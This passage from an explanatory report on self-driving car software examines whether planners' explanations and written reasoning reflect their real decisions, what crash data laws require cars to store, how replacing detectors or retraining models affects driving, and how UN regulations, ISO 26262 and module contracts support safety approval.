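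Both the safety driver and participants in larger online studies predicted the car's behaviour better with CW-Net's explanations. This helps people supervising a car, but a test of prediction does not directly measure whether the explanations are true. Motional and MIT argue that they are true because the planner can act only on the concepts. However, concept-based models sometimes use other learned information despite having a fixed list of concepts, a problem that MIT News calls information leakage in an article on such models in general. The value for "close to cyclist" might then also contain information about the kerb or the lighting.

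The other reason is that CW-Net explains the planner it is built into. Motional reports a difference of under 1 per cent in driving performance between this planner and the original, but two planners with nearly the same average score can still act differently in the one scene that led to a crash. If the car had been driving with the original planner, CW-Net's explanation would only be a good guess about that planner. Motional also ran these tests on an earlier experimental planner with known gaps, so they do not show how often its current software makes such mistakes.

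### Changing the written reasoning

A vision-language-action model writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, which appears to give investigators a direct explanation of what the car did. Researchers can test whether the path follows from the written reasoning by editing the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four models. The researchers kept the camera images the same, replaced each model's reasoning with an altered version and had the model plan again. For instance, they changed "nudge left" because of a stopped truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck on the left.

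They then measured how far the path moved on average. Rewording can shift a path even when the meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured the shift after blanking the cameras. The table gives the shifts in metres. Orion was tested on different scenes from the other three.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
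|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Orion | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and Orion, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Orion's planner receives a summary vector from the language model instead of the text, so its small response is unsurprising. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to the meaning, but even reversing the decision in the text moved its path less than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested lacked the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received, which may be why its response was less consistent.

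These small shifts may not be a defect, because the edited text contradicts the images, and a car that followed the text into a truck would be worse than one that ignored it. The experiment shows that the images influence the path far more than the text does. The written reason an investigator reads may therefore not have produced the decision, though it could still describe it accurately.

Manalu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the unedited text matched the unedited path. For every scene in which a model's text stated a move left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which the path ended. The two matched for AutoVLA in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. They matched for Alpamayo-1.5 in 71 of 155 scenes and for Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may be harsh on the Alpamayo models, whose text often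 describes a small nudge within the lane. On a bend, the road can also determine the side on which the path ends. But the median end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only one centimetre, compared with about seven metres for AutoVLA, so its stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the car would go.

AutoVLA's text thus described its path well but had little effect on it. The text and the path may both follow from the same inputs, such as the images and the driving instruction. If so, engineers could rely on the text to learn what the car is about to do, but it would be little help in working out what would have changed the car's decision.

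In the third experiment, Manalu and colleagues took the object that the model had given as its reason and erased it, along with its shadows and reflections, from the recorded images. They erased 104 to 164 objects per model for every model except Orion. The missing object never appeared in the new reasoning, which is encouraging, but the path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning first described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, yet the path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

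*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested whether ten driving models and three general ones could identify which parts of a scene matter to a car's decision. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk has no effect yet but could, and a parked car on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of 7,285 questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 36.9 per cent, although its planned paths were the fourth most accurate of the 13. Across all models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to path error (a correlation of −0.1).

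This evidence about explanations is indirect, because answering quiz questions is a different skill from explaining one's own plan. Chembu and colleagues also counted answers in the wrong format as errors. When they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory reasoning, its path did not change, but they tested this in only one scene. The larger shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured across 349 driving events are the better estimate.

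The erasing technique may be more useful to a crash investigator than the written reasons. With the recorded images and the exact model, an engineer could erase the pedestrian and run the model again. If the path stayed the same, the model had not been responding to the pedestrian, regardless of the written reasons. The edit must be clean, because leftover traces of the pedestrian could also affect the path. The test would identify the input that the network ignored, but not how to fix the network.

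### What the law requires cars to record

All of these methods depend on stored data. Current rules set different minimum requirements for storing it, and most concern who was driving rather than what the software detected.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a time-stamped log of events such as switching the system on or off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. The log does not have to contain images, object lists or planned paths. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires more data from cars that drive without a driver, including position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version and commands from outside the car, but not object lists. Under US federal rules, event data recorders store values such as speed and braking from shortly before a crash, but not the driving software's decisions.

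California's Vehicle Code goes furthest in helping investigators. It requires a vehicle in autonomous mode to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format, and the data must be kept for three years. The UN's June 2026 rules for driverless systems require vehicles to store safety-relevant data, but how much this helps an investigator will depend on whether it includes sensor data or the messages between modules.

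In a case like Tempe, an event log of the UN type would show that the software was in control until the last moment, but not how its labels for the woman changed. Thirty seconds of sensor data would cover the whole period from the first detection to the impact, and an engineer could rerun it through the same software version. With a modular system, this should regenerate most of the missing messages between modules. With an end-to-end policy, it would regenerate the path, and the engineer could then erase the woman from the images to test whether the path depended on her.

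Sensor data alone may not reproduce the event exactly. The software also uses the route command and tracks from before the recording began, and messages may arrive in a different order in the rerun. Models such as Alpamayo-R1 start planning from random values, so an exact repeat needs those values too. A developer that wants its end-to-end policy to be auditable would have to save them, although no rule described here specifically requires it.

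Access to data and software can be a bigger obstacle than the car's architecture. In the Tempe investigation, Uber held nearly all the relevant data and the only software that could replay it. The Volvo's standard control modules provided an independent check on speed and other vehicle movements, but they kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data. Volvo's driver-assistance module had recorded nothing because its functions were switched off. US law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages arising from that accident. A family suing a developer would therefore have to obtain the original recordings, the software version, and someone able to rerun it.

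## Can one part be replaced without redoing the rest?

Advocates of modular architectures usually claim that engineers can replace one part, such as the detector, without rebuilding or retesting the other modules, as long as its interface stays the same. Experiments support the claim about rebuilding much better than the claim about retesting.

### How a planner adapts to its detector's mistakes

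Suppose the old detector reports every pedestrian one metre closer than they really are. With a stopping margin of two metres, the car stops three metres away. Test drivers find this too cautious, so an engineer lowers the margin to one metre, and the true gap becomes two metres. The new detector then reports the correct distance. It beats the old one on every detection metric and uses the same message format and reference point, but the car now stops only one metre from pedestrians.

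A learned planner can make the same adjustment without anyone deciding on it. If it trains on the old detector's output, it learns that pedestrians are a metre further away than reported. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes how a model fits itself to a badly calibrated input, so that silently correcting the input harms the model. The paper calls the general rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to training settings and data selection as well as to inputs.

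A model becomes harder to replace when developers add a second model to correct its output, and perhaps a third to correct the second. Improving any one of them can then make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old input until engineers have checked the new version with everything that uses it. This costs money, and the frozen copy goes out of date. Their paper draws on experience with machine-learning products and contains no driving experiments, so it explains why a replacement might fail but doesn't measure how often that happens.

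A detector also depends on the cameras that supply its images. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly released detectors on new vehicles. On a car with five cameras, StreamPETR scored 0.041 at detecting vehicles, where 1 is perfect, even with the correct camera calibration. It had learned the image layout, camera height and timing of the car that supplied its training data. Sparse4D had trained on two images per second. At ten per second, it gave parked cars a median speed of 0.41 m/s because it treated small position errors as movement.

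Zhu and colleagues corrected both detectors without retraining them. They converted the new images to look like those from the original cameras, adjusted for camera height and updated the detectors' memory at the original interval. StreamPETR's score on the five-camera car rose to 0.420. They also wrapped these corrections around Autoware's unmodified detector node, which raised its score in a replayed drive from 0.204 to 0.477. The fixed interface saved work because nobody had to change the node's code. But the engineers first had to find out which features of the original setup the detector had learned to depend on, and the interface documentation did not list them.

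### Judging a detector by what the planner does

Standard detection scores cannot show whether a new detector suits the planner. The metric in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares two plans instead. A neural planner first receives the true objects, then the detected ones. Each time, it outputs probabilities for where the car will be at future moments, on a grid of 0.3-metre cells. PKL adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

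PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

The sum runs over the future moments, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are only two possible positions, "stopped" and "driven on". Given the true objects, including a pedestrian ahead, the planner assigns them 90 and 10 per cent. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner assigns them 20 and 80 per cent. The score for that moment is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car far behind, the probabilities stay the same and the score is zero.

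The error that PKL scored worst in a leading detector of the time was a false detection directly in front of the car, which made a truck appear to be moving backwards. Non-expert judges were shown pairs of scenes that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked differently by how dangerous the errors were, and their choice matched PKL's in 79 per cent of 730 responses. Some participants seem to have misunderstood the task, and because only scenes with differing rankings were used, the result doesn't show how often the two scores disagree.

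PKL cannot show whether the planner in the car has adapted to a flawed detector, because PKL's planner learned from correct object labels and a perfect detector gets the best possible score by definition. Engineers could avoid this by scoring detectors with the car's own planner, but *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* warns that they must first verify that planner through benchmarks, simulation or road tests. Even then, the score measures how far the plan moved, whether or not the move was safe.

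*EMPERROR* (2024) trains a model to imitate a detector's typical errors, then searches for plausible errors that push a planner towards breaking safety constraints. Engineers could use this to find out which detection errors their planner can handle before they choose a new detector.

### Do better detections lead to better driving?

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often better detection leads to a worse decision. They ran the same detector on small and larger images and passed both results to a simple braking controller. Across all 850 labeled nuScenes scenes, the larger images changed the quality of the braking decision in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and made it worse in 46.9 per cent of those. Three replacements with clearly better detectors also worsened the decision in 41 to 44 per cent of the frames they affected.

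In one example, the detector missed a bus in the small image but found it in the larger one. The software estimated the bus's distance from a single image and wrongly placed it in the car's path, so the car braked hard for no reason. When a detector finds more objects, the car also reacts to more that are misplaced or don't exist. The same upgrade can also help one system and harm another, as it did in 40 of the 79 frames where it changed the results of both systems being compared.

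These detectors had no training on driving data, which probably makes the harm more common than it would be in a production car. The test also scores only one decision at a time. When Cong and Luong let 70 simulated scenes continue for eight seconds, the final outcome went in the same direction as the single decision in only 57 per cent of them, which they could not distinguish from chance. The study therefore shows that better detection does not reliably lead to better braking in a given moment, but it does not establish how these effects add up over a journey.

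Zhu and colleagues tested longer stretches of driving in 16-second simulations. They gave two planners the output of three detectors, each before and after their corrections. The percentages show how often the car completed the scene successfully.

| Source of detections | Detection score, before → after | PDM-Closed (rules) | Diffusion Planner (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 0.029 → 0.450 | 71.4% → 79.9% | 48.0% → 60.7% |
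| Sparse4D | 0.346 → 0.446 | 79.9% → 80.5% | 56.1% → 58.0% |
| Autoware's detector | 0.204 → 0.405 | 76.3% → 82.4% | 59.4% → 58.9% |
| True object positions | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, drove better with each corrected detector, and best with the true positions. This supports the claim for modularity, because the planner itself did not change. But the size of the gain did not follow the detection score. Of the three corrected detectors, PDM-Closed drove best with Autoware's, which had the lowest score after correction.

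With Diffusion Planner, by contrast, doubling the score of Autoware's detector left the success rate almost unchanged, and four of the six imperfect sets of detections gave better results than the true positions did. This may be because the planner reacts badly to object lists that differ from those in its training, even when they are more accurate. The benchmark comes from a single drive of 13.2 kilometres, so differences of a point or two could be noise, but the gap between the two planners is clearer. Replacing the detector seems safer with a rule-based planner than with a learned one.

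Parts that come after the planner can also be reused. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that refines a planned path and checks that it is feasible. Over 220 simulated routes, the layer raised the driving score of the end-to-end model VAD by 13.6 points and cut collisions from 117 to 97. With the same settings, it also raised the scores of UniAD and DriveTransformer. The layer works on the planner's output paths, so it depends much less on how each network represents the scene internally.

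### Maintaining an end-to-end model

To make an end-to-end policy stop for crouching pedestrians, engineers usually retrain it on more data, because it has no separate detector to replace. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla does this. A new network first runs in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it processes camera images without controlling the car. More than 200 automatic triggers detect signs of error, such as an implausible change in another vehicle's speed, and select recordings to send back to Tesla. Tesla labels these recordings with software, adds them to its training data and a set of tests, and runs the retrained network in shadow mode again.

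Shadow mode covers far more situations than a test fleet could, but it is still an open-loop test. According to the 2024 analysis, Tesla had not explained how it argues that a network is safe enough to move from shadow mode to controlling the car.

Retraining can also make a model lose skills it already had, which researchers call forgetting. A network stores what it has learned in shared parameters, so adjusting them for crouching pedestrians can change how it merges onto a highway. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting by updating two learned planners on seven groups of recorded scenes in sequence. Both planners receive object lists, so the study concerns a learned module inside a modular stack. Before the updates, one of the two, Diffusion Planner, scored 0.823 in simulation and passed 48 of 56 test scenarios. The table shows the results of four ways of updating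 it in the main run.

| Update method | Score after | Passed before, failed after | Failed before, passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust all parameters | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Freeze the network, train small added layers | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Small added layers, plus replay of stored examples | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Small added layers, with changes steered away from earlier skills | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

The added layers alone were enough to ruin the network's driving, even when the network itself was frozen. Replaying 512 stored examples from each earlier group prevented most of the loss. But none of the updates in the main set of experiments measurably improved either planner, and the second planner, PlanTF, scored lower after every update. Training on all the groups at once recovered much of the loss but did not beat the original planners.

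Li, Mao and colleagues built their stream of updates from an existing public dataset and kept the last version from each run instead of selecting the best. A company with a large fleet would have fresher data and would discard bad versions, so its updates should go better. The risk of forgetting applies equally to end-to-end policies, which can lose more because perception, prediction and planning share one set of parameters.

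Comparing a planner with recorded driving can miss damage that shows up in closed-loop simulation. PlanTF's planned paths moved closer to the recorded human driving in 6 of 12 runs, but its closed-loop score fell in all 12. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in an end-to-end planner that drives from a front camera. They trained it further on human driving, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded good complete paths. Its score on recorded drives rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and its collision rate nearly tripled.

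Zhu and colleagues traced the failure to the first half-second of each plan. The retrained planner started its plans 0.70 m/s faster than the car was already going, compared with 0.18 m/s before retraining. Since the car makes a new plan about every half-second and carries out only the beginning of each, it speeds up again each time. If nothing in the scene slowed it, it would gain about 5 m/s in four seconds. The reward was barely sensitive to this extra speed, and making the first part of human paths 1 m/s faster changed the score by less than 0.001.

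Letting the car's speed follow the planner's own decisions during training raised the success rate to 95.2 per cent. The closed-loop test had only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original model had failed on them in recorded tests. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on NAVSIM, the same reward did not reduce success, so whether it does so depends on the data and the model.

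A developer therefore needs regression tests, which rerun every scenario the previous version passed and list those the new one fails. Average scores can hide these losses, because a version that starts passing three scenarios and stops passing three others has the same average as one that changed nothing. The tests also need many scenarios. If a new version passed all 48 scenarios that the old one passed, it could still fail up to about 6 per cent of the scenarios the old one could handle, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Showing that this rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 scenarios without a loss, and more if the scenarios resemble each other.

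Models that are too large to run in the car, such as Waymo's, also need distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the large one. The developer has to repeat this after each update of the large model, and the small model may lose a rarely needed skill that the large one kept. Regression tests therefore have to run on the version that goes into the car, at its real speed and on the car's processor.

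### Replacing a part inside an end-to-end model

Replacing one stage of a modular end-to-end model is harder, because the stages pass latent representations to each other. Even if two camera networks learn from the same labels and both output 256 numbers per grid cell, the numbers will mean different things. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested a small translation layer between a new perception network and the old driving policy. The convolutional version computes each number the old policy expects as a weighted mix of the new network's numbers for the same place. Both networks stay frozen while the layer is trained.

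In the hardest test, the perception network had trained on real recordings from nuScenes and the policy had learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. The layer kept more than 91 per cent of the original driving score and took 0.91 hours to adapt, compared with 22.18 hours for the slower alternative. Losing several per cent of the driving score would still be unacceptable in a driverless car without further work. The adaptation time also excludes testing the combined system, which for an end-to-end model means testing all of its driving.

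### Where the maintenance work falls

Both designs need maintenance, but the work falls in different places.

| Change | Separate modules | One end-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a new type of object | Label examples, retrain the detector, check the planner with it | Collect drives in which people react to it, retrain the model |
| Stop three metres from pedestrians instead of two | Change one setting | Change the training data or reward, or add a rule after the model |
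| Fit different cameras | Adapt or retrain the detector | Adapt the images or features, or retrain the model |
| Add information, such as where a pedestrian is looking | New labels, new message field, changes to each module that uses it | Possibly nothing, if the training data already shows how people respond |
| Check for new faults | Module tests, then tests of the whole car | Mostly tests of the whole car |

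Modules are better for small, deliberate changes, such as adjusting the stopping distance. They also let engineers reject a bad detector after a quick test on labeled images, before running simulations. The end-to-end policy is better when the same change to a modular system would affect many interfaces. Much of the work of maintaining modules lies in the code between them, the "modular spaghetti" that Waymo complained about. Sculley and colleagues observe that a mature machine-learning system may consist of at most 5 per cent learning code, the rest being code that connects it to everything else. End-to-end developers also have supporting code to maintain, because they need software to collect, label and select training data.

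Both designs require testing the whole car. The results for Diffusion Planner show why a modular developer cannot skip this after replacing a detector. The main advantage of modules is that engineers can sometimes show that a change does not affect a particular function. If the traffic-light module sends nothing to the software for highway driving, a new version of it should not affect highway driving, provided that it doesn't take processor time from other modules. Engineers cannot make this argument for a network that uses the same parameters for traffic lights and highway driving. None of these studies compares the total hours that teams spent maintaining each design, so it is still unknown which takes less work overall.

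### How authorities approve an update

UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates, including over-the-air updates, in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. It has been in force since January 2021. An authority first checks the manufacturer's software update management system, the set of procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates, and certifies it for up to three years. The authority does not inspect every later update.

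For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that it is compatible with their hardware and software, and work out which other systems depend on the changed one. It must also assess whether the update affects anything the authority examined when it approved the vehicle type. If so, the manufacturer needs an extended or new approval. Otherwise, it records its reasons and can send the update out. If the installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The driver must also be informed about the update.

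The regulation links software to approvals through the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of the relevant regulation. For lane-keeping systems under UN Regulation No. 157, it is the R157SWIN. One RXSWIN can represent software on several control units, and inspectors can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer has to change it when a software change leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two cars with the same number can therefore run different versions of a detector if the manufacturer judged the difference irrelevant to the approval. An investigator who needs the exact version has to consult the manufacturer's records.

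Regulation No. 156 applies the same rules to small module changes and retrained models. The need for a new approval step depends on how the change affects approved characteristics, so a one-line change to a braking limit may need an extension of the approval while a large update to the music player does not. The architecture still matters, because it determines what the manufacturer can show about a change's effects. A new traffic-light module should be easy to separate from a lane-keeping approval for highways. A new detector would be harder to separate, because Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the car can detect. After retraining an end-to-end policy, the manufacturer would have to show through tests that lane keeping, distance to other cars and emergency manoeuvres still meet the rules.

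The car itself could run some of the compatibility checks. In *Using Multi-Viewpoint Contracts for Negotiation of Embedded Software Updates*, Holthusen, Quinton and colleagues (2016) propose that each component carry a formal contract, which the parked car checks before it accepts an update. In their example, a trajectory module requires an object-recognition service that responds within a time limit. The check would reject a detector that is too slow but accept one that reports pedestrian distances differently from the detector the planner was trained with.

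## Can each function be shown to be safe on its own?

The most direct way to show that a driverless car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes, but this takes too long to repeat after every update. Developers who prefer modules hope to show instead that each module is safe separately. However, it is uncertain whether a car made of safe modules is itself safe.

### Why developers can't road-test every update

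In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research organisation RAND how many miles a developer would need. Their benchmark was driving in the United States in 2013, which cost 1.09 lives per 100 million miles. Let F be this rate per mile, or 0.0000000109. If a driverless car had the same rate, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as the benchmark, the developer needs enough miles without a death to push this chance down to 5 per cent:

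(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ ln(20) / F

The last step works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. Since ln(20) is about 3.0,

n ≈ 3.0 / 1.09 × 100 million miles ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles or so. If one person dies during that driving, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the developer would have to record about 96 deaths.

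Stricter targets take even longer to demonstrate. *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Klamann, 2024) reports that a 2022 EU regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same formula, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 mph.

The formula also requires every test mile to carry the same risk as the miles customers will later drive, and the software to stay the same throughout. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in the calculation, but the company had kept changing its software. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would need some 16 months to cover the full distance with one version.

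Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.01. About 14 million miles without such a crash could show that a new version beats the human rate. Waymo reports driving 4 million miles a week, so its fleet would cover that distance in less than a month. A large fleet can therefore check a single version for serious injuries, but only after passengers have started riding in it. Waymo treats its crash figures as validation after the fact and decides on each software release through a separate safety case.

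In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) quotes an exchange in which Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Koopman calls the RAND calculation dated. Koopman's objection makes road testing look weaker, because he questions how much a developer could conclude about acceptable safety even after driving the miles it calls for. Ladkin adds that aerospace researchers had published similar arguments almost 25 years earlier.

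### How ISO 26262 divides a safety requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with the whole car and list what could happen if an electronic system malfunctions, for example that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in such a situation and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. In a driverless car on city streets, the ratings for this failure lead to the strictest level, ASIL D. The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path".

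Next, engineers divide the safety goal into requirements for individual parts. The detector must report the pedestrian in time, the planner must command a stop, and the brakes must stop the car. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL, and they break it down further into hardware and software requirements. Testing goes in the opposite direction, from small software units to combined parts to the complete vehicle.

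Because ASIL D is expensive to meet, the standard lets engineers split a requirement between redundant parts. For example, a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector could each meet the requirement at ASIL B, as long as either can do the job alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers still have to follow the ASIL D rules when integrating them.

This breakdown does not let a supplier declare a detector safe by itself. Klamann points out that engineers may find most faults in component tests, but under ISO 26262 the final safety argument can be made only for the complete system. The standard covers malfunctions, so it does not address a detector that works as designed but misses people who crouch. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings of the intended function. Erz (2026) argues in *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der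 Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen* that the two standards together leave structural gaps for highly automated driving, and adds steps for defining the ODD, analysing scenarios and including legal requirements.

### Contracts between modules

Contracts offer a stricter way to divide the work. A contract is a pair K = (A, G), where A is an assumption about a module's surroundings and G is what the module guarantees if A holds. A module M meets its contract if

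A and M together imply G

Two modules fit together if the guarantee of the module that sends data implies the assumption of the one that receives it:

G₁ implies A₂

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that a team can develop its component independently because the contract contains everything the team needs to know about the other components.

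Suppose a car drives at up to 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), and its developer wants to show that it stops before reaching a pedestrian standing in its lane. The contracts, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight, no fog, clear view of the pedestrian | Reports any pedestrian in the lane within 25 m, after at most 0.1 s |
| Planner | Receives such reports with a delay of at most 0.1 s | Never exceeds 13.9 m/s; orders full braking within 0.1 s of a report |
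| Brakes | Dry road | Reach 6 m/s² within 0.1 s of the order |

The delays add up to 0.3 seconds, in which the car travels 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres. Braking takes another 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres. The car needs about 20 metres to stop, so a detection range of 25 metres is enough.

Suppose a supplier offers a more accurate detector that takes 0.5 seconds longer. The total delay rises to 0.8 seconds, so the car travels 11.1 metres before it brakes and needs about 27 metres to stop. It would hit a pedestrian 25 metres away at about 5 m/s (19 km/h). Engineers can reject this detector without putting it in a car, because its response time breaks the contract. They could also accept it and change another contract, for example by limiting the car to 13.1 m/s or requiring a detection range of 28 metres.

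The check can also be too strict. The car would still stop in time with a total delay of 0.6 seconds, so a detector 0.3 seconds slower than the original would violate its contract without endangering anyone. Engineers could relax the contract, but they would have to redo the calculation for the whole chain.

Some replacements need no new calculation. If a new detector makes no additional assumptions and guarantees a range of 30 metres instead of 25, with the same delay, it also meets the old contract. In contract theory, the stricter contract is called a refinement of the old one.

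No module in the table guarantees daylight or a dry road, so these assumptions become limits on the car's ODD. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28 metres to stop, and even the fast detector no longer prevents a collision. The car has to recognise the wet road and slow down, which requires another module with its own contract.

No learned detector reports every pedestrian, so a realistic contract would state a rate, such as missing at most one in 10,000. The formula is the same as in the road-testing calculation, so showing this rate with 95 per cent confidence takes ln(20) / 0.0001, or about 30,000 different pedestrians without a miss. The strongest practical argument for testing modules separately is that a developer can record these pedestrians and test every new detector on the recordings, which would be far quicker than driving 275 million miles.

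The contract can also be wrong. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024), which applies the method to shipping, requires engineers to check that each component meets its contract, that the contract describes the component correctly, and that the components interact as their contracts state. It proposes simulation for exploring and testing the contracts. For example, a detector that always reports a pedestrian 25 metres ahead would meet the detector contract above, but the car would never move. The contract also needs a limit on false alarms, which is easy to forget when the main concern is missing a pedestrian.

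### Approving modules separately at TU Darmstadt

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have tried to develop a procedure for approving a vehicle's modules separately. They worked with the four UNICARagil prototypes (a shuttle, a taxi, a family car and a delivery vehicle), which share one service-oriented architecture. Separate approval would let a developer use the same approved module in all four. Klamann's dissertation starts from the ambitious hypothesis that engineers can test modules thoroughly enough to skip integration and vehicle tests altogether without making the assembled car less safe. Suppliers could then take over some of the responsibility for safety from carmakers, which Klamann expects would also strengthen the suppliers' market position.

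To find out what this would require, Klamann wrote the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each safety claim to its supporting reasoning and evidence. One branch contains the argument that engineers can specify the modules so completely that together they are equivalent to the specified system. Another contains the argument that the module tests are valid and complete. Another covers mistakes that engineers could make while dividing the system into modules. Where the argument has a gap, Klamann marks the remaining uncertainty in the diagram so that a reviewer can see it.

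Much of the uncertainty concerns what happens at the interfaces. Klamann and Winner argue that engineers approve modules wrongly because they know too little about how other modules behave, how the modules depend on each other and what a module's output does to the car. The format they propose therefore describes much more than the type and range of each value. Klamann illustrates it with the trajectory that the planner sends to the controller:

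| Category | Contents | Example for the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Format, units, reference point, source | Acceleration in m/s², in steps of 0.01 |
| Semantics | Meaning, normal variation, accuracy, timing, known irregularities | How old the trajectory can be, and how much its age varies |
| Influencing factors | Conditions and modules that change the data | Start-up, changes of driving mode, particular traffic scenarios |
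| Impacts | Effects on other modules and on the car | Ranges of acceleration to which the car should respond alike |

Some of these entries would have caught problems described earlier. The reference point would show a planner's developers that a new detector measures distance from the rear axle instead of the front bumper. The entry for irregularities could warn the controller's developers that two planners may send trajectories at the same time if the middleware connects the services wrongly. The description can also rank errors by their consequences. Klamann would rate mistaking a pedestrian for a traffic sign as worse than mistaking the pedestrian for an animal, because the planner expects a sign to stay where it is.

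Established methods miss some of these problems. A failure mode and effects analysis, which is common in the car industry, covers what happens when a part deviates from its specification, so it can't detect a problem when the specification is wrong and the part follows it exactly. Klamann's format also covers normal behaviour, so engineers can notice when a planner's permitted output would make the car do something dangerous.

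The evidence that the format works is encouraging but limited. Klamann matched faults found in tests of the UNICARagil vehicles to at least one entry each in the format, and argued that this information would have helped engineers find or avoid them earlier. Klamann already knew the faults, so the exercise does not show that engineers filling in the format beforehand would have thought of the right entries.

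Klamann also reports that, without running the complete system, engineers can predict how a module's output will affect the whole car accurately enough only for very simple systems, which undermines the original hypothesis. He expects them to revise the interface description several times, with tests in simulation and in the real vehicle, before its predictions are valid. Separate approval would then save vehicle tests on later updates, but not on the first version. Saving tests on updates is harder with learned modules, because the industry has no accepted method for working out what a change to a trained network affects, so engineers repeat the tests.

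### What nobody wrote into the contract

Approving a module separately shows only that it meets the requirements engineers thought to specify. In the Tempe crash, Uber's rules were each defensible, but together they kept the software from predicting that the woman would cross. Each module could have met a contract containing these rules, and the car would still have hit her.

The Darmstadt paper *Towards a Data-Based Interface Definition to Support a Modular Safety Approval* (2024) acknowledges that methods relying on expert knowledge have difficulty showing that a specification, a risk analysis or a set of module tests is complete. It proposes deriving the interface definition partly from data. For example, simulated drives might show that the object list near a school contains 80 people, when the planner's developers had assumed at most 30. The researchers tried the approach as a proof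 of concept on a simulated modular vehicle with a reduced ODD. Data can reveal conditions that experts forgot, but only if those conditions occur in the data, so the approach reduces omissions but does not prove that none remain.

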